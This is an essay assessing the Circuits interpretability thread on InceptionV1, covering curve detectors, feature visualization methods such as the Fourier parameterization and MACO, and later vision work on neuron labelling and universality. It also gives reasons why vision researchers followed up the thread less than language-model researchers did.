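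Leavitt and Morcos suggested an experiment for testing features, using curves as their example. A researcher would switch off curve-detecting neurons and measure accuracy on round objects. If individual neurons matter, accuracy should fall in proportion to how selective each neuron is for curves. The researcher would then remove the "curve" direction, a combination of several neurons, and see whether accuracy fell further. The comparison would show whether the network relies more on single neurons or on features spread across many.

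This experiment would have suited the Circuits thread, since the thread's first claim allowed for features spread across several neurons. The researchers had identified the neurons, and they had the labelled images and the tools to remove a neuron's influence. But the curve articles concentrated on what makes the neurons fire and how the network builds them, and don't appear to report how removing the neurons affects accuracy on round objects.

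The thread's evidence that a neuron matters comes mostly from the weights leading out of it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, for example, ranked the neurons in the next layer by the strength of their connections to these detectors. Eight of the top 20 helped to detect boundaries, which makes sense if a change from sharp to blurred texture often marks the edge of an object. This shows that later neurons receive the information in a sensible way, but not how much worse the network would be at recognising objects without it.

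Olah's slides describe a more direct test, which removed the right-facing head and neck detector. This is the kind of causal result that Leavitt and Morcos wanted, and the resulting error was specific to one direction. But Olah gave it only one line in a talk, and the thread never included a full experiment with error rates and a comparison with other neurons.

Later researchers, such as Rajaram and colleagues, included comparisons of this kind. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that circuits in CLIP, tested alone, did about as badly as random ones of the same size. Restoring about 3–4% of the most active features outside the circuits nearly brought the original results back, but restoring features around random circuits did not. The circuits were therefore necessary in this test but not sufficient, which a diagram of them can't show.

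### Whether other networks have the same circuits

Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that inspecting pictures doesn't scale to the number of models and training settings researchers would need to check. The thread was open to this criticism because it examined one network so closely. *Zoom In* showed a few examples from other networks but didn't measure how similar the neurons were.

The thread's best response to these doubts is its later work on high-low frequency detectors. The researchers noticed that InceptionV1's design might be partly responsible for its neat wiring, because a narrow layer forces information through few neurons before it reaches these detectors. But the same two components also appeared in networks without this bottleneck. This was a test of the finding, since a different result would have shown that the pattern was an accident of the design.

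For layers that were not directly connected, the test used a rough calculation that left out the steps that set negative values to zero. The researchers acknowledged that this is "not a great approximation" of how the network behaves. All the networks were convolutional, and nearly all were trained on ImageNet. The thread contains no comparable evidence for curve detectors or higher-level features.

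Newer networks may also be harder to study in this way. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the photograph-choosing task on nine networks. They collected more than 100,000 responses covering 767 neurons. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some of the latest appeared to be harder. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't make interpretation easier.

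This result weakens the hope that the same approach would work equally well on other networks, though it doesn't contradict the thread's findings about InceptionV1 and even suggests that the team chose a good network to start with. Morcos and colleagues had found a possible reason for the difference. Batch normalization, a training technique that became common after InceptionV1, made individual neurons less selective for single categories while increasing the total information they carried about categories. If something similar happens with simpler features, a newer network could have the same features as InceptionV1 but fewer neurons that respond to only one of them.

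### The case for interpretability as a natural science

Olah and colleagues expected some readers to find their work too qualitative. They compared interpretability to the fields without a paradigm that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn described, in which researchers don't yet agree on what to study or how to judge results. They therefore proposed borrowing the standards of natural science.

"Zoom In" argued that circuits are suited to rigorous study because they are small. It is very difficult to say anything both precise and true about a whole network, but it is feasible to predict how editing the weights will affect a few neurons. For a small enough circuit, the prediction becomes a question of mathematics. The article acknowledged that such claims cover much less than the behaviour of the whole model, but expressed hope that researchers could eventually combine many of them into larger explanations.

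Others have since defended a similar view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include falsifiability in their definition of the field. They point out that researchers can observe a neural network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part of it, which natural scientists can rarely do. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to more recent research and rates the hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work as weakly to moderately falsifiable, which is better than much earlier interpretability research but well short of the ideal.

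The defence applies better to individual circuits than to the thread's general claims. Leavitt and Morcos gave "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" as an example of a very weak hypothesis, because "foundation" is too vague to test. The thread's first claim, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, has much the same problem. Olah and colleagues said they intended their claims partly as advice about how to study networks, and advice can be useful without being falsifiable. But proving that a particular neuron detects curves does not show that features are fundamental.

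The thread also tested fewer predictions than its defence of falsifiability might suggest:

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As an image rotates, one curve detector should stop firing and the next should start | Rotated photographs | The detectors took over from one another |
| Curve detectors should prefer curves to angles | Drawings that changed gradually from angles to curves | Rounder shapes produced stronger responses |
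| The proposed algorithm should be enough to detect curves | A network with weights set by hand | It responded much like the original to drawn curves |
| Other networks should build high-low frequency detectors from similar parts | Analysis of weights in three other networks | The same two components appeared |
| Removing a right-facing head detector should harm recognition of animals facing right | Removal of the detector | The network misclassified them |
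| Editing the dog-head circuit should change its behaviour as expected | Planned for a later article | Never published |

The test with angles was useful because it could have counted against the claim that the neurons detect curves. Curve detectors respond to a wide range of curves and slightly to straight edges, so they might have been responding to almost any shape with the right orientation. The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could alter the response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues described the neurons as "fragile and non-robust", which is an important qualification to the claim that they detect curves in general.

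The hand-built network was the thread's most demanding test, but *Curve Circuits* compares only the responses of the final curve neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same output as the model from one that also matches the steps in between. To show that the networks worked in the same way, the researchers would also have needed to compare the earlier layers. A match there is plausible, because they had based the artificial weights on the original ones. They also didn't say in advance how similar the responses had to be, so it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure.

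In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for curve detectors. Four concern what the neurons respond to, using feature visualizations, photographs, drawings and rotated images. The other three concern how earlier neurons produce the response, how later ones use it, and whether a hand-built copy works. Together these are much more convincing than images alone, because an error in one method would probably not appear in all the others. Leavitt and Morcos included Olah's 2020 work in a list of papers that they said often made claims "based solely on visualization or qualitative properties". That criticism is unfair to the curve detector work but more accurate for the car and dog-head circuits, where *Zoom In* relied mainly on images and selected weights.

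The thread's last argument was that Robert Hooke's drawings of cells were also qualitative, and that microscopes had gone largely unused as scientific instruments for about fifty years before he published them. This is a reasonable defence of looking closely before measuring. But biologists came to accept cells because other people could see them through a microscope and then use them to explain something else. The thread included tools and images of the neurons, so anyone who doubted the curve detectors could easily check the same ones. The dog-head circuit needed the promised weight-editing experiment more than the curve detectors did, because it spans four layers and involves the kind of high-level feature that sceptics doubted most.

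## Which methods and ideas did vision researchers take up?

Vision researchers used the tools and ideas around the Circuits thread much more than its analyses of circuits. Feature visualization spread furthest. Some researchers also took up the problem of neurons with several unrelated meanings, or the question of whether different networks learn the same features. All of these are older than the thread, so researchers who used them may have taken very little from it. Few researchers used the methods that were most plausibly new, such as reading the weights between hidden layers.

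### What the thread introduced and what it popularized

Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea of feature visualization in 2009. Other groups spent the next eight years trying to make the images less noisy. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) combined several of their techniques into the version that became popular. Looking at the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly was also an established method by then.

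Olah and colleagues acknowledged drawing on earlier work in *Zoom In*. They described three of their seven arguments for curve detectors as classic methods from visual neuroscience: looking at natural images that make a neuron fire, showing the neuron artificial stimuli, and plotting how its response changes as a stimulus changes. They borrowed the term "circuit motif" from systems biology for a pattern that recurs in many circuits. They also noted that earlier researchers had suggested universality, sometimes under the name "convergent learning".

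Even the thread's best-known polysemantic neuron, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, had already appeared in *Feature Visualization*, which suggested that neurons were "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. *Zoom In* added an explanation, superposition, and supported it with the weights leading out of the car detector. Feature visualization alone could not have provided that evidence, because it doesn't show where a neuron's inputs come from.

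The thread's more original methods were therefore the ones that involved weights, including the reconstruction of a circuit by hand.

### How feature visualization works

Feature visualization resembles training, except that the program changes the image and leaves the weights alone. It starts with random noise and runs it through the network. It then calculates, for every pixel, whether a small change would raise or lower the chosen neuron's activation, adjusts the whole image slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. If f(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x, the program is looking for

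x* = the image x that makes f(x) as large as possible

In a convolutional network the same neuron appears at every position, so f can be its activation at one position or the sum of its activations over all positions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the sum for most of their pictures.

This simple version doesn't work well because it produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. The authors did not fully understand why, but they thought one important cause was that many layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the calculated changes.

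The first remedy is to transform the image at random before each step. The program then looks for an image with a high average activation over many transformations τ:

x* = the image x that makes E[f(τ(x))] as large as possible

E stands for the average. A noise pattern may excite a neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, so a small shift can stop it from working, but a shifted curve is still a curve. In the 2017 article, the program moved the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and moved it again by up to 8 pixels. It drew new random values at each of 2,560 steps, so it did not need to calculate the average exactly.

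The second remedy changes how the program describes the image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture to very fine stripes. The Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths of these waves, and its inverse, F⁻¹, converts them back. The program adjusts the strengths, z, instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

The weights w are larger for the slow waves than for the fine ones, so the same change in z alters broad shapes more than fine detail. This matches photographs, where slow waves carry most of the energy. The authors treated colours similarly, because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together.

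Earlier researchers had tried blurring the image after each step, but blurring removes real edges along with the noise. The Fourier version allows fine detail to build up if the neuron consistently asks for it. The authors could not tell whether it only made the search faster or also led to different images. With both remedies, the program maximizes

E[f(τ(F⁻¹(w · z)))]

A single image can still mislead, because a neuron may respond to several things. The researchers therefore generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For one neuron, the single image showed eyes and the curved top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly detects the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

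With these remedies, a feature visualization is the image with the strongest response that the program could find under certain conditions, not simply the image that the neuron responds to most. Researchers chose those conditions partly because the results looked better to people. In experiments, people also learned less from these images than from photographs.

### Lucid and the move to newer networks

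Software helped the method spread. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid, a free library for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. Its notebooks ran in a web browser, so readers could reproduce the article's images with a click, without installing anything. Lucent later adapted Lucid for PyTorch, the framework that most vision researchers came to prefer. OpenAI Microscope, a website that opened in 2020, offered finished visualizations of the neurons in several well-known vision networks.

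Other tools also build on Lucid, including Xplique, a library of explanation methods from a group of French and American researchers. Someone could therefore use the Circuits team's software without reading any of the team's writing on circuits.

By 2022 many vision researchers had moved from convolutional networks to transformers, and it was unclear whether feature visualization would work on them. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found that it gave clear pictures for the feed-forward layers, which process each patch of the image separately, but noisy, unreadable ones for the queries, keys and values, the sets of numbers that attention layers use to decide how patches exchange information. The researchers applied the method to 38 models.

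They thought the number of neurons explained the difference. In the model they studied most, the queries, keys and values each have 768 dimensions, while the feed-forward layer expands to 3,072. They suggested that the smaller spaces force many concepts to share dimensions, while the larger one has room to separate them. They didn't test this directly, and the layers differ in other ways.

The images from transformers seemed to have better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks, so the researchers covered the main object in ImageNet photographs and checked whether the models could still name the category. On a normalized measure, a standard transformer had the right category among its top five guesses about 32% of the time, compared with about 19% for ResNet50. This is a good use of feature visualization because the conclusion rests on the accuracy test, not on how the images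 look.

Ghiasi and colleagues adjusted pixels directly rather than using the Fourier method. They penalized differences between neighbouring pixels and added random shifts, noise and colour changes. They cited *Feature Visualization* and "Multimodal Neurons", a separate article on CLIP by several of the thread's authors, but none of the nine Circuits articles. They therefore adopted methods from the same group of people, but not from the thread itself.

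In the NeurIPS paper *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the Fourier method. They found that it fails on large modern networks no matter how many transformations the program applies. When they visualized the categories of a vision transformer, the images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. They didn't see this in older networks such as VGG, and suggested that giving extra weight to low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep.

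Their method, MACO, gives the program less freedom. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks and troughs lie. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the program change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

The fine waves can't dominate the image because their strength is fixed. The decision to fix it draws on older experiments in which people recognized objects mainly from phase. Fixing the strength also halves the number of values the program has to adjust, and the program needs only two kinds of transformation, random crops and added noise.

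Fel and colleagues used MACO and an older method to generate images for 500 ImageNet categories, then tested them on six other classifiers. For images made from a modern residual network, the classifiers recognized the intended category 82% to 97% of the time with MACO, compared with 20% to 64% with the older method. MACO's images were also more similar to real photographs of the category, but this is less impressive because the method builds the average properties of ImageNet photographs into every image.

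The researchers also ran a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment with partly covered photographs. Among 174 participants, those who saw MACO's images did significantly better than those who saw images from the older method. The older method's images helped no more than seeing no images. But the test covered only the networks' final neurons, each of which stands for an ImageNet category. It doesn't show that MACO helps with neurons in the middle of a network, which the Circuits team wanted to understand.

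More realistic images can also activate the network less. In one model, removing MACO's random crops and noise more than doubled the activation but made the images look less like photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledged that a more realistic image isn't necessarily a better explanation, and that a network's flaws might show up only in images that look unnatural.

Their paper says that feature visualization became popular after the 2017 article, but that the tricks it needed had limited its wider adoption. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the same account in nearly the same words, and calls the work of Olah's team "seminal and influential". That praise is for the 2017 article, which came out more than two years before the thread.

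### Polysemantic neurons and superposition as problems to solve

The thread's vocabulary spread partly because it gave other researchers a name for a problem they kept encountering. In their review, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat polysemantic neurons as a major challenge for mechanistic interpretability. They list separating mixed features among the field's main tasks, along with finding where a network represents a feature and discovering circuits.

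Researchers sometimes described similar problems without using the thread's terms. Ghiasi and colleagues explained their unreadable images by saying that a transformer packs too many concepts into too few dimensions, which is close to superposition. They called the result a "jumbling of features" and compared it to the neurons in "Multimodal Neurons". A search for "superposition" could easily miss their paper, but treating it as evidence of the thread's influence would be an overstatement.

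Both PURE and the pruning method of Hamblin and colleagues used circuits to separate a neuron's meanings. Gorton instead applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, a method that does not use the neuron as the unit of analysis.

Researchers had applied this approach to vision transformers by 2025. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people judged sparse autoencoder features and ordinary neurons without knowing which were which. The paper describes one feature that responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

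The thread's first claim was about directions, but most of its case studies began with a single neuron. Autoencoders therefore fit the claim better than they fit the case studies. Researchers who took superposition seriously had a reason not to repeat those studies in the same form.

### Testing whether networks share features

The thread had compared only a few early features across similar networks. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., ICCV 2023) looked for shared features across eight much more varied models. Some had learned from category labels, some from captions, and some from images alone. Three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images instead of classifying them.

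The researchers needed a way to match neurons without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method has five steps:

1. A GAN generates 1,600 images, and the program records where each of its neurons is active in each image.
2. The other models process the same images, and the program records the same kind of activation map for their neurons.
3. The program resizes the maps to a common size and calculates how closely each GAN neuron's activity follows that of every neuron in another model.
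4. It keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches.
5. It keeps the GAN neurons that have a match in every other model, and groups together those that do much the same thing.

The third step uses the ordinary correlation coefficient. If a and b are the two neurons' activations at one position in one image, and ā and b̄ are their averages, then

correlation = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

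The sums run over every position in every image, so two neurons match only if they are active in the same places in the same images.

The researchers found about 50 shared concepts for a typical set of images and models. These included parts of objects, such as noses and ears, and more general features, such as outlines, shading and the colour red. Using GANs, the researchers could also change the matched neurons' activity and search for an image that fit the change. For example, reducing one neuron's activity removed the beer from a glass in the image.

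This is broader evidence for shared features than anything in the thread. The models differed in design and training, so it is hard to attribute the matches to a peculiarity of InceptionV1 or to ImageNet's categories. But 50 concepts is few for models with thousands of neurons each. The true number of shared features could be much higher, because the method misses a feature if any of the models spreads it over several neurons.

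Correlation is also a weaker test than the one *Zoom In* had called for. Olah and colleagues warned that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated and still be different features. In a similar case in the Rosetta paper, matched neurons in two models seemed to detect a dog's tongue, but they were also active in a picture where the tongue wasn't visible, at the place where it would normally be. They may have been responding to the surrounding face. The Rosetta researchers did not compare the weights leading into the matched neurons, so they tested the universality claim for features but not for circuits.

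Dravid and colleagues cite *Zoom In* once, in a list of works that generate images to activate neurons, and don't discuss its universality claim. They compare their method mainly with Network Dissection, whose fixed list of concepts they wanted to avoid. They also say that all previous work had analysed a single network, although *High-Low Frequency Detectors* had compared similar neurons and their weights in several. So *Zoom In*, which made the universality claim prominent, may have contributed little to the best-known test of it in vision.

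Later researchers extended the comparison to newer models. Dravid and colleagues had failed to find matches in diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) presents matched neurons from diffusion transformers and OpenCLIP at four sizes, as well as matches between language models. The 2025 study of vision transformers also reports familiar features, including edges, curves and smooth textures, and describes them as universal. The curve detector is still a good example of a common feature, though few people have checked whether other networks build it in the same way.

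### Labelling neurons automatically

The Circuits team inspected neurons by hand, which was too slow for researchers who wanted to label thousands of them. Network Dissection labeled neurons automatically, but only with the concepts on its list.

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free descriptions. Their method, MILAN, collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most and marks the regions where it is active. An image captioning model proposes descriptions d of what these regions, E, have in common, and the program chooses the one with the highest score:

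score(d) = log p(d given E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these regions that way. The second raises the score of descriptions that people would rarely use for any neuron, so a specific phrase can score higher than a vague one. One neuron's description mentions grass near animals, which distinguishes that neuron from one that responds to any grass.

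To train MILAN, the researchers showed people image regions that activated about 20,000 neurons from seven models. Three people described each neuron, which produced 60,000 descriptions. On models whose neurons were not in its training data, MILAN's descriptions matched people's better than Network Dissection's did. For one version of AlexNet, MILAN scored 0.38 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and Network Dissection scored 0.24. The researchers also used MILAN's descriptions to find neurons sensitive to written text in a classifier that had learned to rely on misleading text. Removing those neurons made the classifier more accurate.

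Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for new human descriptions. They used CLIP, which had already learned from captions how well a text fits an image. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each word on a long list fits each image in a collection. The standard list is the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records how active each neuron is.
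3. Each neuron receives the word whose scores best match its pattern of activity, with most attention to the images that activate it strongly.

CLIP-Dissect labelled every neuron in five layers of ResNet50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on neurons in the final layer, where the correct label is the name of a category. In a network that recognizes scenes, CLIP-Dissect chose the exact name for 58% of these neurons and Network Dissection for 44%, using the same list of concepts. People who judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons found that they fitted well about 65% of the time. The other cases include neurons without any clear meaning, so not all of them are labelling errors.

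CLIP-Dissect and MILAN are both based much more on Network Dissection than on the thread. CLIP-Dissect takes its name and aim from Network Dissection, and MILAN uses Network Dissection's way of choosing images and regions. David Bau and Antonio Torralba worked on both Network Dissection and MILAN.

These papers cite the thread mainly as an example of manual work. Oikarinen and Weng list work by Olah and colleagues from 2017 and 2020 among methods that give high-quality explanations but take too much effort. Hernandez and colleagues cite a 2021 work by Cammarata and colleagues, probably *Curve Circuits*, as evidence that manual inspection had revealed features missing from earlier lists, such as orientation and spatial relations. They wanted to find such features automatically, and the thread gave them a better idea of what a labelling method should be able to detect, but it did not supply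 such a method.

Automatic labels are a poor substitute for the thread's more careful studies. MILAN uses only the images that activate a neuron most, and for one of the curve detectors many of those images showed clocks, which could suggest the wrong label. Marking the active regions may prevent some of these mistakes, but it can't show how the neuron behaves when it fires weakly. A single label is also a bad fit for a polysemantic neuron. For example, MILAN's description of a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

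The labels themselves now need checking, and *CoSy* (2024) proposes a way to evaluate them. It also points out that MILAN's use for other tasks is limited because it depends on its own set of human descriptions. The 2025 study of vision transformers still relied on people to interpret features and called human judgment the "gold standard".

### Methods that few researchers took up

To help others read weights, the team released notebooks for TensorFlow and PyTorch with *Visualizing Weights*. The paper began with an easy technique because the team thought interpretability methods often fail to catch on when they are hard to use. A neuron in a hidden layer may have a grid of weights for each of several hundred earlier neurons, which is too many to draw. The technique summarizes them as three grids and shows these in red, green and blue as one small colour image. The image can show at a glance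 whether the weights have any spatial structure, but it doesn't explain what the neuron does.

A second technique from the thread roughly estimates one neuron's influence on another several layers later by multiplying the weights between them. The article includes a case where this goes wrong. Some boundary detectors respond to a change from fine to smooth texture and also to the reverse. An earlier neuron that detects fine texture excites them in one case and inhibits them in the other, so the two effects cancel in the calculation and the neuron seems to have no influence.

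Few vision researchers outside the team have used these techniques in published work. Hamblin and colleagues' diagrams come closest. Oikarinen and Weng examined weights and found that strongly connected neurons usually represent similar concepts. This general finding is useful, and researchers could obtain it for a whole network in minutes. But like Rajaram and colleagues' method, their analysis treats each connection as a single number and loses the positions of the weights.

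Rebuilding a circuit by hand appears to be rarer still. None of the vision papers that followed the thread's work on circuits repeated this test. The automatic methods show which parts of a network matter by keeping some of the original network and measuring what it can do. Writing the weights from scratch also requires understanding the algorithm well enough to reproduce it.

Cataloguing whole layers had a more mixed reception. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect can describe each neuron in a layer separately, but unlike the thread's overview of early vision, they don't group neurons into families or explain how the families relate. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* is closer to the original idea, because people interpreted features from every layer of three transformers and sorted them into categories. The features came from sparse autoencoders, though, so the catalogue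 describes directions in each layer instead of individual neurons.

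## What explains the amount of follow-up in vision?

Few vision researchers analysed circuits between 2020 and 2023, and the number has grown slowly since. Researchers who study language models took up the idea much faster. Nobody appears to have surveyed vision researchers about the reasons, and people seldom write papers about projects they decided against. Most of the evidence therefore comes from dates, comparisons with similar work, and some remarks by people who did work on circuits.

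There are five main explanations, and each leads to different expectations:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The articles appeared outside conferences | Other Distill articles and self-published work also drew little follow-up |
| Analysis by hand took too much work | Follow-up grew once programs could do most of it |
| There was no benchmark to win | Circuit papers did better when they included a numerical comparison |
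| The authors moved to Anthropic and to language models | Vision work stalled after 2021, while people with the right skills studied language |
| Vision moved from convolutional networks to transformers | New work used transformers and methods designed for them |

### Publication outside conferences

"Feature Visualization" was also a Distill article, with some of the same authors, and its method spread widely, so vision researchers did not ignore everything published outside conferences. But the article offered a tool, which people can try on their own network without trusting anyone's conclusions. Someone who builds a paper on the curve circuits has to persuade reviewers that the earlier finding is sound, and reviewers may care where it was published. Vision researchers may therefore still have given findings in Distill less weight than those in a conference paper.

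The *Transformer Circuits Thread* from Anthropic, the AI company Olah joined after OpenAI, is a closer comparison because it also reports findings. The team explains on the site that it would previously have submitted such articles to Distill, but published them itself because the journal was on hiatus. Distill's editors had worried that an article on one organisation's site would seem to belong to that organisation, which might put off outside collaborators. Anthropic's site also looked less like a journal than Distill, with informal notes, exercises and some "very rough" talks alongside the longer papers.

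Language researchers followed up Anthropic's work even though it was self-published. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the work on induction heads excited people who already studied the insides of language models. They also describe a "flurry" of work after Anthropic's 2023 report on sparse autoencoders, and cite eleven examples. One is a 2024 work by Gorton, probably the study that returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the network studied in the Circuits thread. If so, Anthropic's 2023 report on language models did more to bring a researcher back to that network than most vision papers had.

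The two threads also differed in how widely their findings applied. An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated text. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier and "Aunt" comes up again, it helps the model predict "Sally". Neel Nanda, who worked on this research at Anthropic, told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that the team first found induction heads in toy models with two layers, and then in every transformer it examined, up to 13 billion parameters. They formed at the same point in training as the models became good at using earlier text. Readers therefore learned something about an important ability of nearly every language model, while the curve circuits explained only a small part of one image classifier.

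Publishing outside conferences still limited who saw the work. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and that many language researchers didn't know this community existed. Sonia Joseph describes a similar gap in vision in *Bridging the VLM and Mech Interp Communities* (2024). Joseph studied vision models in a training programme for AI safety researchers before joining FAIR, Meta's AI research group, as a visitor. People at FAIR were mostly unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability, Joseph found, though a few followed it closely and the group had its own work on interpretability.

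This is one person's impression of one laboratory, and it concerns the field in 2024, not the Circuits thread. It also doesn't show that the venue was the reason, because researchers can miss a conference paper on a subject that doesn't interest them. Some vision researchers certainly knew the thread, because the papers on automatic labelling cited it as an example of careful manual work, though they took a different approach.

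### The labour of analysis by hand

Cammarata and colleagues needed months to study one family of neurons, and that much work would discourage most people. The later vision papers fit this explanation well, since nearly all of them used a program to choose the neurons or connections.

But language researchers also did slow work by hand. In the AXRP interview, Nanda described a "painstaking" analysis of a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. He found that the model used trigonometric identities to get the answer. Researchers at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had traced how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, handles a simple grammatical task. Nanda said at the time that he could hand few productive parts of this work over to a Python program. Automation had hardly begun, so it can't explain why language research had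 grown by then.

Language researchers had an easier way to start. They could study a transformer with one or two layers, small enough for one person to understand a good part of it, and then look for the same mechanism in larger models. The Circuits team instead began with a network of about 10,000 neurons. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, who wanted to promote this research in vision, recognised the problem and released toy vision transformers with one to four layers in *Prisma* (2025) so that researchers could test ideas on them first.

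*Prisma* attributes part of the delay in vision to a shortage of software tools. It presents a toolkit that gives researchers access to the internal activity of more than 75 image and video models and includes more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders. According to Joseph and colleagues, there was no other open-source toolkit specifically for mechanistic interpretability in vision. Language researchers already had TransformerLens, a library by Nanda that lets them record or change any activation inside a model.

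The researchers who offer this explanation were releasing a toolkit, so they had an interest in saying that the field needed one, but they claim only that the lack of tools was "partially" responsible. The shortage probably held back the work of 2023 and 2024 more than the first response to the thread. In 2021 anyone could browse InceptionV1's neurons on OpenAI Microscope and run the thread's notebooks, yet few vision researchers published anything based on the model's weights. Tools for transformers and autoencoders were scarcer.

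### The lack of a benchmark

Vision researchers often show that a method is worthwhile by beating earlier methods on a shared test, but no such test existed for explanations of curve detectors. Both circuit papers at main vision conferences included numerical comparisons, but without seeing the rejected papers, it is hard to tell whether the comparisons helped them get accepted.

The success of Network Dissection fits three of the five explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them. The paper appeared at CVPR, its method ran automatically, and researchers could test later methods such as CLIP-Dissect directly against it.

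The lack of an agreed test for circuits can't be enough to stop a field from growing, because language researchers didn't have one either. In 2023, Nanda listed a consensus on "what does it even mean to have identified a circuit?" among the things the field still needed. People were working on standards of evidence, but a lot of research had already gone ahead without them.

The lack of a benchmark may have mattered more in vision because of who was doing the work. A safety researcher could post a finding on LessWrong and get useful comments, and perhaps a grant, but a doctoral student in vision usually needed conference papers. This is an inference from the two communities' habits, since no such student seems to have said that they gave up on circuits for lack of a benchmark. If the inference is right, the venue and the benchmark were part of the same problem, because students had to publish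 at conferences whose usual tests didn't suit this kind of work.

Joseph made a related complaint in 2024, writing that vision interpretability lacked a gold standard and that some common claims about which layers are easiest to interpret were closer to folklore than to scientific findings. She was collecting a dataset of human labels to test those claims.

In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman gives a more technical reason for the neglect of models that combine images and text: researchers lacked good ways to corrupt an image. Many causal experiments on language models need a pair of inputs that differ in one respect. In an example from Nanda, a researcher runs a model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is and saves its internal activity. The researcher then runs it on the same sentence with the Colosseum as the building, and replaces one piece of its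 activity with the saved version. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that piece must have carried the information about which building the sentence named.

Two photographs that differ only in the object they show are harder to find. Researchers can sometimes manage without a perfect pair. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Joseph and Nanda (2024) changed a vision transformer's answer from a tabby cat to a Border collie by replacing the output of one attention head in this way. Rudman's explanation is plausible for causal tests on recent models. It explains less of the response to the thread, because researchers can read the weights between two neurons, or delete one of them, without a second image.

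A commenter on Joseph and Nanda's post thought images were in some ways easier to study than language. Image models are much smaller than language models that do comparably impressive things. Researchers can also often construct an image for which they know the ideal output, but nobody knows the ideal probability for every possible next word in a sentence.

### The move to language models

Language models were improving quickly in 2020 and 2021, and many researchers, including the Circuits authors, switched to studying them. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't say how many of the Circuits authors went to Anthropic, but Olah and Shan Carter both co-wrote its 2023 report on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic published its first articles on transformer circuits in December 2021, eight months after the last Circuits article. The team wrote that it wanted to find out whether people could reverse engineer language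 models into understandable programs, and that this work built heavily on the original thread.

In that announcement, the team said what it planned to do next, but not why it left vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the likely motive for the wider community. Many of its members, they write, entered the field because they thought language models could become an existential risk and hoped that understanding them would help. Nanda similarly told AXRP that he wanted to be able to detect whether a very capable system was deceptive, and that he hoped researchers would eventually understand a model like GPT-5. Studying an old image classifier could help these researchers develop methods, but they were worried about more capable systems.

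Even in 2024, people who wanted to study images had to justify it to this community. Joseph and Nanda called it "crucial" to build up the field beyond language. One commenter replied that this was odd, since mechanistic interpretability hadn't yet done anything useful in any domain, but accepted that some variety was a reasonable bet.

The move also took the research to a field that was better prepared for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the approach as "crucial and novel within computer vision", where interpretability mostly meant saliency methods. In natural language processing, researchers had already spent years testing what information a model's layers contain and which neurons or attention heads the model depends on. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the ACL conferences.

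These researchers sometimes criticized the newcomers. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the workshop's founders, complained in 2023 that a paper on controlling language models had failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. Others said that particular results were "not new", or joked about the time of year when people reinvent probing, an established method of training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda had credited activation patching, the method in the Eiffel Tower example, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had used it in 2020.

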